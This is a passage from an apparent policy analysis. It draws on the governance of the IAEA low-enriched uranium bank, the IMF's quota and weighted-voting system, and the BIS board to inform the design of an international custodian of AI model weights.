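He also doubted that the Director General could tell a political cut-off from a commercial dispute. The agency does not know the terms of fuel contracts, and suppliers and customers usually leave such disputes to three arbitrators, who can take months or years. The published conditions no longer depend on whether the cause was commercial, but the Director General must still decide which circumstances are exceptional.

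### Keeping the decision away from the Board

The Board first gave up case-by-case approval in November 2009, in its resolution on the reserve at Angarsk. Russia's ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, said that nobody could interfere with the Director General's decision, which would be "free from the political environment", as Harvey reports in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*. The NTI gives much the same reason for the design of both reserves, saying that applicants know the criteria beforehand and a neutral third party applies them.

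Requiring a Board vote to release fuel would have undermined the bank's value as insurance. The main nuclear suppliers hold designated seats on the Board, and a government that had just cut off a customer would be unlikely to vote to replace the lost fuel. It could also press other members to vote with it. With fixed conditions, a state deciding whether to build an enrichment plant can check its eligibility years before any crisis, whereas it could only guess the result of a future vote.

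The NTI concedes that states the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the Director General as objective. The Board appoints the Director General with the approval of the General Conference, so the political disputes that the design keeps out of each release decision can arise over the appointment instead. A custodian that copied the bank would have to expect more conflict over choosing its head than over any single release.

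The two reserves differ in who physically controls the fuel. At Angarsk, the uranium belongs to Russia until it reaches the port of St Petersburg. The US State Department's *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009), a cable asking American embassies to lobby for the reserve, notes that Russia would issue any export authorisations under its own law. This is hard to reconcile with Berdennikov's claim that nobody could interfere. In Kazakhstan, the agency owns the fuel and controls the store, which it rents for one euro a year, according to Arms Control Today (2015). The plant's technical staff may enter without the agency's permission only in an emergency. The agency still needed a transit agreement with Russia to move uranium in and out. A custodian of model weights could send them anywhere in hours, but if it first had to get an export licence from a producer, it would depend on that producer as the Angarsk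 reserve depends on Russia.

### Eight opponents, none converted

The Board normally works by consensus, but it voted on both reserves. Horner reports the vote counts in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

| | Angarsk reserve, 27 November 2009 | IAEA bank, 3 December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 23 | 28 |
| Against | 8 | 0 |
| Abstained | 3 | 6 |
| Absent | 1 | 1 |

None of the eight states that opposed Angarsk voted for the IAEA bank a year later. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board by then. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. Of the states that sat on both Boards, only India and Kenya moved from abstaining to voting in favour. Azerbaijan was absent from the first vote but had said it supported Angarsk.

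Lobbying may explain part of the change. The 2009 American cable had already asked governments that could not support Angarsk to abstain. A European diplomat told Horner that the United States lobbied hard in 2010 and had learned from the earlier vote, when some states complained that they had too little time to consider the plan. This suggests that a custodian could win board approval for its release rules by patiently lobbying the doubtful members, without persuading the states that objected most.

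India voted for the bank even though it could not buy from it, because it has placed only some of its nuclear facilities under safeguards. In its statement, India said it would like to take part in such schemes as a supplier.

### Would assured fuel cost them enrichment?

According to a Vienna diplomat cited in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, the states that refused to support Angarsk feared for their rights under Article 4 of the NPT. Article 4 recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that observe the treaty's limits. Some early proposals for fuel banks had required recipients to give up enrichment. Later versions dropped this requirement, but the suspicion remained that once supply was guaranteed, other governments would say that nobody needed their own enrichment plant. In 2009 the Non-Aligned states, a large bloc of mostly developing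 countries, rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the grounds that it was "sensitive".

The sponsors answered in the plan for the IAEA bank, which states that a right to buy from it "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle, and that members remain free to establish or expand their own production. Russia told the agency's General Conference in 2010 that use of its reserve was voluntary and that it was imposing nothing on anyone. The agency's staff defended the word "sensitive" by saying that the Board itself had applied it to enrichment and reprocessing when setting rules for technical cooperation.

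These assurances protected the legal right, but the objectors were right about the motive. Harvey, who is sympathetic to the idea, says the promoters mainly cared about proliferation and wanted as few national enrichment plants as possible. An American official told Horner that this was the top concern for the United States, though some other supporters saw the bank simply as an insurance policy. The text does not stop a supplier from citing the bank when it later urges a country not to enrich uranium.

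The other complaint, that the conditions were political, came up in March 2011, when the Board approved a British-led scheme that had no stock of fuel. Instead, a supplier state would promise not to interrupt deliveries or make demands beyond compliance with international obligations and its own published export standards. Iran had no seat on the Board, but its ambassador called the eligibility criteria "discriminative" and said they would politicise the agency, according to GPS Daily's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal*. Britain's ambassador replied that the arrangement was entirely voluntary and did not change any state's rights. That reply addressed enrichment but not Iran's point about who judges eligibility, which Iran's own record made easy to ignore.

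A custodian of AI weights would find the first objection harder to answer. The sponsors of the fuel bank won votes by promising that recipients would give up nothing, but the common rules that states accept in return for access to AI could well limit their training of advanced models. A government that gave up its own programme would depend on the custodian much more than any state depends on the fuel bank.

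### A bank without customers

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024) reported that, according to the plant that houses the bank, no state had requested fuel from it by August 2024. An IAEA team inspected the store in September 2025 and was pleased with how it worked, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025), but the team was checking safety and security, not the release procedure.

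The lack of requests does not prove that the bank has failed, since the agency designed it for rare use. Several explanations fit. Suppliers may see less point in cutting off a customer that has a fallback. The market may also have worked, as the Board expected when it approved Angarsk, or a state in difficulty might find the terms unattractive.

The bank is therefore decent evidence that governments will agree on release conditions in advance and let an official apply them, but it doesn't show that the official will approve a release when a powerful member objects. Governments may also have found it easy to give up a vote because the stock is so small. It is roughly one full load for a typical reactor, and the American official thought it too little to matter to a country with India's needs.

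### Fuel burns, weights stay

A reactor uses up its fuel, so each sale reduces the bank's stock until the bank uses the buyer's payment to replace what it sold. Two large requests at once could exceed what the bank holds. A custodian of model weights could give a copy to every eligible state and still have the weights, so it would not need to charge for restocking.

The same property makes a wrong release of weights much worse. A state that misused fuel from the bank would have a known quantity of material and would need enrichment machines to make it strong enough for a bomb. Inspectors can count fuel cylinders, but they can't count the copies of a released file, and nobody can recall those copies. Ho and colleagues warn that the dual-use nature of general-purpose AI might prevent a distributing body from sharing beneficial systems widely.

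The two kinds of release also call for judgement at different points. For the fuel bank, the hard part is deciding whether supply has failed, as Goldschmidt saw. The safeguards conditions mostly require the Director General to look up a conclusion inspectors have already reached. With AI, it would often be easy to establish that a cut-off had happened, as it was in June 2026. It would be harder to judge whether a user could find a substitute, because someone would have to decide if a weaker open model was good enough.

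The safety conditions would be even harder to assess. No inspectorate publishes a yearly finding on whether a ministry can protect model weights from theft, or whether its security services have used a model to attack a neighbour. Until one does, a condition such as "adequate security" would in practice leave the decision to the custodian's head. That official would be blamed for a leak but very little for a refusal, so refusing would usually be safer. Beneficiary states could at least ask for a deadline for deciding each request and a published statement of which condition an unsuccessful applicant had failed.

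## The International Monetary Fund: votes in proportion to economic weight

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, negotiates its conditions with each borrower, whereas the fuel bank applies conditions that every state can read in advance. The IMF's board then decides on the loan. Votes on the board are roughly proportional to what each state pays in, and states with larger economies pay in more. AI producers would probably ask for a similar rule in a custodian, arguing that they supply the weights.

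### One number, four uses

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, a sum it commits to the Fund. The Fund measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account. According to the Diriyah Guiding Principles, a text on reform (IMF, 2026), a member's quota determines its compulsory contribution, most of its voting power and its share of any new SDRs the Fund issues as reserves, and guides how much it may borrow.

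The Fund's borrowing limits are more flexible than its allocation of votes. Blomberg and Broz (2013), in *The Political Economy of IMF Voting Power and Quotas*, describe a normal limit of 100% of a member's quota a year and 300% in total, but in 2002 the Fund lent Turkey more than 15 times its quota.

Each IMF member gets one vote per SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The IMF lists the American quota as SDR 82,994.2 million, which works out to 831,394 votes, including the same 1,452 basic votes. The United States therefore has 276 times Ethiopia's quota but only about 186 times its votes.

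Basic votes made up 11% of the total when the IMF began. They lost importance as quotas grew, and even after a reform that tripled them they come to only 5.5%, according to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. The formula that they set out for calculating quota shares has four variables:

| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
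| GDP | 50% | Output over three years, valued 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries |
| Openness | 30% | Payments to and from other countries over five years, apart from financial flows |
| Variability | 15% | How far foreign receipts and capital flows swing around their trend |
| Reserves | 5% | Official reserves, averaged over a year |

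The Fund adds up each country's weighted shares, raises the total to the power of 0.95 and rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. The exponent slightly narrows the gaps between countries, so an economy 200 times as large as another on all four measures gets about 153 times its share.

The formula only guides the negotiations in which members settle their actual quotas. Britain and France have had exactly equal quotas since 1992, which Blomberg and Broz cite as a sign that politics influences quotas.

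If a custodian copied the IMF's whole system, a single number would determine both a state's voting power and the access it could expect. Beneficiary states join because they have little to contribute, so they would get little of either. In *A Challenging Imperative*, Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) suggest that the IMF consider separating these roles. They regard this as one of the more ambitious reforms for the IMF, but a new institution could separate the roles from the start.

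### Twenty-five directors, three thresholds

Every member appoints a governor to the Board of Governors, which normally meets once a year and delegates most business to a smaller Executive Board. The Executive Board had 24 directors until 2024, when members added a seat for sub-Saharan Africa (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2024*, 2024). A few members with large quotas, including the United States, Japan and China, each choose their own director. The others form groups called constituencies, each with one director who must cast all the group's votes the same way. A state that disagrees with the rest of its constituency therefore has its votes counted for the side it opposes.

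Ordinary decisions, including loans, need a majority of the votes cast. Setting the interest rate on loans takes 70% of all votes, and changing quotas takes 85%. The United States has 16.49% of all votes, so it can by itself block a change in quotas but not a loan.

The Articles of Agreement, the Fund's founding treaty, apply all three thresholds to a member that breaks its obligations. A simple majority can bar it from borrowing. If it persists, 70% of the votes can suspend its voting rights, and after that a majority of the governors, holding 85% of the votes, can expel it. Advanced economies have about 60% of the votes, so they could bar a member from borrowing without any developing country's support, but they could not expel it. The IAEA's Statute exposes its members to the same risk.

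### Counting swings

A state with 16.49% of the votes may have more or less than that share of the power. In its early years, the council of what is now the European Union gave Luxembourg one vote and the other five members two or four each, and a motion needed 12 votes to pass. Since the other members' votes and the threshold were all even numbers, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

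The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote changes the outcome. The calculation starts with every group of members that could vote in favour. A member has a swing in a group if the group wins with that member and loses without it. A member's index is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings for all members.

In a body where A has 40 votes, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 15, there are 16 possible groups of members voting in favour, counting the empty group. If a motion needs 51 votes, eight of these groups win: AB, AC, AD, BCD, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A has a swing in six of the seven winning groups it belongs to. The exception is ABCD, because B, C and D can win without A. B has a swing only in AB and BCD, C only in AC and BCD, and D only in AD and BCD. There are 12 swings in total, so A has an index of 6/12, or 50%,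 and the others each have 2/12, or 17%, even though B has ten more votes than D.

At a threshold of 70, only ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD win. A now has four swings and the others have two each, so A's index is 4/10, or 40%. Yet A has gained a veto, because the other three have only 60 votes between them. Any other member needs a partner to block a motion.

In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman proposed measures that help to explain this. A member's power to prevent is its number of swings divided by the number of winning groups, or how often it could defeat a motion that would otherwise pass. Its power to initiate (also called the power to pass) is its number of swings divided by the number of losing groups, or how often it could rescue a motion that would otherwise fail. Coleman also measured the whole body's power to act, as the share of all possible groups that win.

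| Threshold | Body's power to act | Index: A / each other member | Power to prevent: A / each other | Power to initiate: A / each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 50% / 17% | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% |
| 70 | 25% | 40% / 20% | 100% / 50% | 33% / 17% |
| 90 | 6% | 25% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 7% / 7% |

As the voting threshold rises, every member finds it easier to block a decision and harder to pass one. The Banzhaf index doesn't reflect either change, because it measures only how the swings are divided among the members.

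Beneficiary states need the power to initiate action if they have no access until a motion passes. Once they have access that continues by default, they need the power to prevent action. An index that combines the two powers is a poor guide to how much a particular vote matters to them.

The method also shows that weighted voting can leave some members of a custodian with votes but no power. Suppose the two producers, the United States and China, have 40 votes each, and the beneficiary states have 20 between them, which they always cast together. At a threshold of 51, any two of the three can win, so each has an index of one third, and the beneficiaries are as powerful as either producer. At a threshold of 70, the two producers must agree, and their votes are enough to win. The beneficiaries' index is then zero, although they still have 20% of the votes.

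### A veto with an index of 2.91%

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Banzhaf index for all 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors at every threshold from 50% to 87%. These are the results for six of the largest members:

| | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% | 2.22% |
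| Index at 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% | 2.05% |
| Index at 85% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.73% | 2.59% |

With a 50% threshold, the United States has much more power than its share of the votes suggests. The other members are many and small, and if they vote independently, their votes largely cancel out, so one large block often decides the outcome. With an 85% threshold, the United States has a veto, but its voting power index falls to the same figure as Germany's.

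Every winning group needs the United States, because the other members together hold only 83.51% of the votes, short of the 85% required. Almost every winning group would also fail if Japan left, but for a different reason. A winning group can leave out members with up to 15% of the votes. There are an enormous number of ways to leave out dozens of small states, but a group that leaves out Japan has less than 9% to spare for everyone else. Nearly all winning groups therefore include all the large members, lack many small ones and barely reach 85%, so they would fall short without Japan.

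Petróczy's figures show how lopsided the list is. A member's number of swings is the number of winning groups that include it minus the number that do not. Japan's index matches the American one to two decimal places, so fewer than one winning group in 500 can be without Japan. Even Brazil is missing from only about one in eighteen.

Coleman's power to prevent doesn't distinguish the two countries either, since on the same figures it is 100% for the United States and almost 100% for Japan. The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin, and coin tosses hardly ever produce an 85% majority. The difference appears in actual votes, which are held after years of negotiation, when most members support the reform. If Japan alone then votes against it, 93.86% of the votes remain in favour and it passes. Only the United States can block a reform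 alone, though other members can do so together.

Petróczy looks for the threshold at which power best matches votes, and finds it at 58% or 60%, depending on the measure of distance. At 58% the American index is 16.94%, close to its share of the votes, and about 26% of all possible groups can pass a motion, against roughly half at a threshold of 50%. The result suggests that negotiators who cannot agree on weights might make progress by adjusting the threshold. But the right figure depends on the membership, so a custodian with two dominant producers would need its own calculation. It would also have to repeat the calculation as members joined, because power doesn't always move in the same direction as votes. Petróczy cites Dreyer and Schotter's finding that 38 countries lost voting weight but gained power on the Banzhaf index under an amendment to the IMF's Articles.

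### What strict use of the formula would do

Emerging and developing economies produce about 60% of world output, measured at purchasing power parity, but have only 40% of the votes. China has slightly fewer votes than Japan (6.08% against 6.14%), although it produces over 18% of world output and Japan produces 3.5%, according to Colodenco and colleagues. Members must review quotas at least every five years, but they usually apply the quota formula only to newly created quotas, which leaves old advantages largely in place.

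If members reallocated all quotas strictly by the existing formula, the American share of the votes would fall to 13.99% and China's would rise to 13.84%. The United States would lose its veto, which requires more than 15% of the votes. But any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block the reallocation. Colodenco and colleagues therefore count a reform as politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their ability to block and China does not gain it.

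The poorest members would also lose from strict use of the formula. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia would all have smaller shares, because their economies have grown too slowly. Up-to-date economic weights mainly help whichever large economy is growing fastest, although states that depend on an institution sometimes assume that they would benefit. In a custodian that weighted votes by AI capability, up-to-date figures would probably give China, or some new producer, a larger share, and a state without advanced models might have less than before.

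Colodenco and colleagues prefer a simpler formula that gives GDP 85% of the weight and variability 15%, with a stronger adjustment in favour of small economies. According to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, this would raise the quota share of developing economies other than China from 32.04% to 36.2% while keeping the United States above 15%. Another option is to increase basic votes, which could rise to 14.3% of the total before the United States lost its veto. China's share would then fall, however, so it would need a separate quota increase.

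In April 2026 members agreed on the Diriyah principles, which contain no new formula. The eight principles call for quota shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protection for the poorest members and no excessive change in any member's share in a single review. The last condition would rule out doubling China's share in one step. The G-24, a group of developing countries, welcomed the principles as "an important milestone" in its *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026). The principles commit members to reducing the gaps in representation, but let the members who benefit from those gaps decide how quickly to reduce them.

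### Waiting for Congress

Even a reform that leaves all voting shares unchanged can stall. In December 2023 members completed the sixteenth quota review by agreeing to raise every quota by 50%. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that the United States would keep its veto and that its commitment to a separate lending arrangement would shrink in return. The increase still needs American consent, which requires congressional approval.

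Congress has been slow to approve the quota increase. Its spending bill for 2026 left the increase out, Lawder reported for Reuters. The House committee's bill for 2027 also omitted the wording the administration had requested, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. In June 2026 a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), would have authorised an increase of about SDR 41.5 billion in the American quota.

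The Fund has repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent to quota increases. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that on 8 May the Executive Board moved it to 15 November. On 14 October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He also wanted a new quota formula for later reviews. The Executive Board can extend the deadline by a majority of the votes cast, so members can keep the offer open for years, but the increases cannot take effect without US consent.

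The IAEA's amendment to enlarge its Board needs approval from about fifty more governments, whereas the IMF's increase could take effect if the legislature of just one of its 191 member states agreed. If a custodian's charter gave a producer a veto over amendments, beneficiary states would depend on that producer's domestic politics as well as on its foreign ministry, which might well support them.

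### Easier terms for Security Council members

The American veto does not cover loans, and the five largest Western shareholders (the United States, Germany, France, Britain and, by this count, Japan) together have only 36% of the votes. Formally, they need allies to approve or refuse a loan, but their interests may still shape lending.

Comparing friendly and unfriendly borrowers would not answer this, because America's friends may also have healthier economies. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013) used temporary membership of the UN Security Council as a measure of political importance that had little to do with a country's finances. Ten states hold these seats for two years each and must then leave, and regional customs largely determine whose turn it is. While a state is on the Council, the major powers have a reason to want its vote.

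The researchers used the IMF's own database, covering up to 314 loan programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008, to calculate the average number of policy conditions per quarter. Countries outside the Council averaged 8.3 conditions and Council members 6.6. When the researchers compared each country with itself at other times and controlled for its debt, recent elections, loan size and American aid, among other things, Council members had about 30% fewer conditions. They conclude that the Fund's major shareholders trade softer terms for influence over the Council.

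Their earlier study, *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008), covered 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that Council members were also more likely to have an IMF programme at all.

The evidence is good but uneven. A count of conditions does not measure how harsh they are, and one severe budget target could hurt more than five minor reporting duties. Council members' programmes covered slightly fewer policy areas, but this difference was not robust. Some results for particular types of condition also lost statistical significance when the researchers restricted the sample.

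Kenya is also a difficult case for this explanation. Its programme of 1996 to 1999 averaged two conditions per quarter, compared with 3.75 to 5.25 in its other programmes, and on the Council it voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. But the programme began in March 1996, seven months before Kenya won its seat. The explanation works only if the shareholders expected Kenya's election, which is possible, since African states take turns on the Council.

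Zimbabwe fits better. According to press reports that the researchers cite, the United States threatened it with additional IMF conditions in 1992 if it voted against US wishes on Iraq. Zimbabwe supported both resolutions in question. The Fund required only two measures before paying the first instalment, while the average programme required about eight.

None of this shows that weighted votes cause the favouritism. Powerful states also buy support in bodies where every member has one vote, and the five shareholders could not have imposed these terms by voting alone. The favouritism looks more like the "invisible weighting" that Zamora described, in which the staff and smaller members know what the largest ones want. The risk for beneficiary states is that a board might approve every application for release and still give friends of the producers easier terms on security, monitoring or permitted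 uses.

If a custodian published the conditions attached to every release, a state could at least see when its neighbour had received better ones. The Fund kept its agreements with borrowers secret for many years and has put nearly all of them online only since 1999. Researchers could detect the difference in treatment because they had records to compare.

### Do contributors pay more when they control more?

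Margaret Thatcher expressed the creditors' objection to equal votes when she refused to trust British money to a bank "totally run by those on overdraft". Blomberg and Broz formalise this objection in a model where rich countries pay into a common insurance fund and poor countries draw on it. The rich countries fear moral hazard, meaning that insured governments may take more risks, and want enough control to attach conditions. The model compares a fund where contributions bring votes with one where they don't.

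The clearest case is the one where rich and poor countries have equal influence apart from their votes. The share of income that goes into the fund is then

t = gd / (4a + 2gd)

Here d is the rich countries' share of world income minus the poor countries' share, a is the political cost of raising the money at home, and g is how much contributions increase voting power. If contributions bring no votes, g and t are both zero, so nobody pays. If d is 0.4, a is 1 and g is 0.5, members contribute about 4.5% of their income. Raising a to 2 reduces this to about 2.4%. Blomberg and Broz expect the political cost to be higher for right-wing governments, which tend to distrust international organisations.

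They tested the model on actual quotas from general review years between 1975 and 2003. Even after allowing for the Fund's formula, countries with a larger share of world income had larger quotas, and the effect was weaker under right-wing governments. This agrees with the model but does not test its central claim very directly, because all the data come from an institution where votes follow quotas. They cannot show what the same countries would have paid if votes had been equal.

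Other evidence is mixed on whether contributors need control in order to pay. Part of the IMF's lending capacity of about $1 trillion comes from borrowing arrangements with its members, which give them no additional votes. But the lenders in the largest of these arrangements must agree before the IMF can activate it, so they keep some control. Donors pay into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund even though the recipients form an equal voting bloc. Congress has not yet approved the sixteenth review even though the United States would keep its veto, which suggests that control is sometimes not enough to make a contributor pay.

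The argument is stronger for a custodian than for most funds, because only a few states can supply advanced models and each of them can refuse. But it justifies only as much control as producers require before they will deposit their models. A producer worried about dangerous releases needs some way to stop them, but not a majority of the votes on the budget, the choice of the custodian's head, or the suspension of a beneficiary whose conduct has not changed.

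The IMF's history also shows why weighted votes were once easier to accept. Blomberg and Broz compare the early Fund to a credit union, whose members save at some times and borrow at others. Until the late 1970s, advanced economies took more than 60% of all IMF loans, and Britain was the largest single borrower from 1947 to 1978. A government voting for strict conditions knew it might soon face them. After that, rich countries largely stopped borrowing, apart from a few smaller European ones after 2008, and the Fund divided into lenders who set the terms and borrowers who had to accept them. A custodian of AI weights would have this division from the start.

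### A second majority

Few reformers expect the IMF to give every state one vote. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) argues that this change would never win enough support, because wealthy countries believe their economic strength should count, and calls for a more incremental approach. The usual compromise is a double majority, in which a motion needs a majority of both the weighted votes and the member states. According to Petróczy's literature review, Rapkin and Strand proposed a system of this kind in 2006 to balance sovereign equality against economic power.

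The IMF has 191 members, so a motion would need the support of 96 states as well as half of the weighted votes. Advanced economies make up about a fifth of the membership, so they could no longer pass anything by themselves. Developing countries could block any motion if they voted together, but they would still need votes from advanced economies to pass one.

Requiring a second majority, like raising the threshold, can only block motions that would otherwise pass. Beneficiary states would therefore want this requirement for suspensions but not for releases.

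The IMF already counts states as well as votes for its most serious decisions. Amending the Articles takes three-fifths of the members holding 85% of the votes, so any 77 states can stop an amendment, however small they are. Expulsion also needs a majority of the governors. But the Articles do not require a majority of states for the earlier step of barring a member from loans, which a state in need of money would feel first. A custodian's charter could require majorities of both states and votes at the equivalent step, and the producers would lose little if they could still stop a new release.

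## The Bank for International Settlements: permanent seats for the founding central banks

Customers of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, Switzerland, ask for their own money back, whereas a government that borrows from the IMF asks for money that other members paid in. The BIS's *Statement of account* (2026) puts customers' deposits on 31 March at SDR 428 billion, or about $583 billion, including about $66 billion in gold. The BIS looks after its customers' assets every day, while the nuclear fuel bank has yet to serve a customer. Six central banks also have permanent seats on the BIS's board, for reasons that date from 1930.

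Governments set up the BIS in that year to handle the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. Today it belongs to 63 central banks, whose countries together produce about 95% of world output, according to the BIS. They use it as a meeting place, a research centre and a bank. A central bank holds reserves of foreign currency and gold, which it can use to pay for imports or support its own currency. It needs to keep these reserves somewhere safe and be able to draw on them quickly.

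The BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) counts about 200 central banks, monetary authorities and international organisations as customers. Since only 63 central banks are members, well over a hundred customers have no vote. Customers can keep money in accounts repayable on demand or at notice, deposit it for a fixed term, or buy tradable BIS securities with terms of one week to five years. The BIS invests the currency and earns a margin on it. It also offers gold accounts and trading, and can arrange refining or exchange gold in one place for gold in another.

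### Six seats by right

According to the BIS, Article 27 of its Statutes allows up to 18 directors. The governors of the central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats. Together they may appoint one more director, who must be a national of one of their six countries. The other eleven directors are elected from among the governors of other member banks. All 18 seats are full in 2026. One of the directors, John Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, must be the joint appointee, since he is not the governor of a member bank.

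The six central banks with permanent seats differ slightly from the founders. The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) names the central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Britain, Italy and Japan, and a group of private American banks that included J. P. Morgan. Japan gave up its rights in the peace treaty of 1951, so its governor must now be elected to the board by the other directors. Belgium has kept its seat at the BIS, although it lost its claim to a producer's seat at the IAEA.

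The sitting board chooses the eleven elected directors. It elected the governor of the Saudi central bank in November 2025 and the new governor of the Bank of Korea in May 2026, each for three years. The members as a whole elect no directors, so they have less control than IAEA members, who elect most of the IAEA's Board.

Members vote at the general meeting in proportion to how many of the bank's 568,125 shares were issued in their country. Votes therefore follow subscribed capital, roughly as they do at the IMF. According to the BIS's *Annual General Meeting*, the yearly meeting distributes the profit, approves the accounts, adjusts directors' allowances and picks the auditor. An extraordinary meeting must approve any change to the Statutes or the capital, or the bank's liquidation. Members' votes don't decide who sits on the board or what happens to a customer's account. If the producers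 offered beneficiary states generous voting weights in a custodian's assembly, those states should check what the assembly decides before accepting.

The table sorts the board of 2026 by region. Europe here includes Russia, Türkiye and the European Central Bank (ECB).

| Region | Member banks | Founders' seats | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35 | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | ECB, Sweden, Switzerland |
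| North America | 2 | United States (two, with the joint appointee) | Canada |
| Latin America | 6 | none | Brazil, Mexico |
| East and South Asia | 5 | none | China, India, Japan, South Korea |
| Middle East | 4 | none | Saudi Arabia |
| South-East Asia | 6 | none | none |
| Africa | 3 | none | none |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2 | none | none |

Eleven members belong to regions without a director. Europe is well represented overall, but no national central bank from central or eastern Europe has a seat. The euro area has five directors for one currency, four from founding central banks and the president of the ECB. In 1930 Belgium, France, Germany and Italy each had their own currency. They still have separate seats, although the reason for this has weakened since then.

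Seats do not follow deposits either. Customers in Asia and the Pacific supply 60% of the bank's currency deposits, and four of the 18 directors come from there. Europe supplies 8% and has eight directors. Blomberg and Broz argued that contributors to the IMF want control in return for their money. The BIS figures do not necessarily contradict this, because BIS depositors get their money back with interest and so are not really contributors.

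When the ECB and the central banks of China and Mexico were elected to the BIS board in 2006, a BIS spokeswoman described a policy of rotating the additional seats among central banks outside the G10, a group of rich economies. There were no plans to keep the ECB or China on after their first three years, according to *European, Chinese and Mexican central banks join BIS board*. Twenty years later, all three are on the board. It would be hard to leave out a central bank as important as China's, but every seat that stops rotating leaves one fewer for other central banks. Beneficiary states promised rotating seats in a custodian would need term limits in its charter, as the IAEA has for its elected members.

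The founding countries also hold most of the posts within the board. Their directors chair all four of its advisory committees, which deal with administration and the budget, audit, banking risk, and the appointment of senior managers. But nobody from the five largest founding countries chaired the board itself between May 1940 and March 2010. The post went to central bankers from the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden and Belgium, and for ten months in 2009 to Guillermo Ortiz of Mexico, the only chair so far from outside Europe and the United States. The large founders may have been holding back out of courtesy, but nothing obliged them to. The four chairs since then have come from France, Germany, France again and, after a board election reported by the BIS (2026), Italy.

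### The founders give up their majority

Until 2019 the rules favoured the founding countries even more. The board had up to 21 seats, and each of the six permanent directors could appoint a second director of the same nationality. The six countries could therefore hold a majority of 12 seats, leaving at most nine for everyone else.

The BIS (2017) announced a reform that cut the board from 21 seats to 18, reduced the founders' appointees from six to one, and raised the number of elected seats from nine to eleven. The founding countries' share of the seats fell from 57% to 39%. Jens Weidmann, then the chair, called the change "a historic achievement" and expected a better balance between regions. Central Banking's *BIS rewrites statutes to boost board diversity* described the result more bluntly, as less influence for the European directors.

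Article 27 is one of the few articles with a stricter amendment procedure. An amendment must win two-thirds of the board and a majority at the general meeting, and Switzerland must then pass a law approving it. Switzerland may do so only with the agreement of the other governments that signed the 1930 convention, so Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Switzerland all had to consent. Each had a veto, including Switzerland, which had no permanent seat. The United States has a permanent seat but had no say at this stage, because it never signed the convention.

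The shareholders approved the reform in November 2016, all six governments had agreed by May 2017, and the new article took effect in January 2019. The IAEA's 1999 amendment is still not in force, probably because it is much harder to get approval from two-thirds of a large membership than from six governments. But any one of the six could have blocked the BIS reform permanently.

The founders can no longer pass a motion by themselves, but they may have given up less power than the seat count suggests. Another change to Article 27 would need two-thirds of the 18-member board, or 12 directors, and only 11 are elected. If the founders' seven directors all object, the change fails by one vote before any government has to consider it, so together they can still protect their own seats. However, the seven may not always vote together. They are central bankers, many of them legally independent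 of their governments, and the reform passed a board on which the founding countries could have blocked it.

Founder seats would help a custodian of AI weights avoid the IAEA's quarrel over which countries are most advanced. But a country that began to build advanced models five years after the signing would need the existing board's votes to get a seat. A beneficiary state could accept founder seats more easily if they expired, say after ten years, unless the members voted to renew them. The founders would then have to gather votes to keep their seats, whereas at the BIS anyone who wants to end the permanent seats has to gather the votes.

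### Why outsiders leave their reserves there

A central bank in Africa or South-East Asia can deposit its country's reserves with the Bank for International Settlements, though nobody from its region sits on the board. This has at least four possible explanations, and some have stronger evidence than others.

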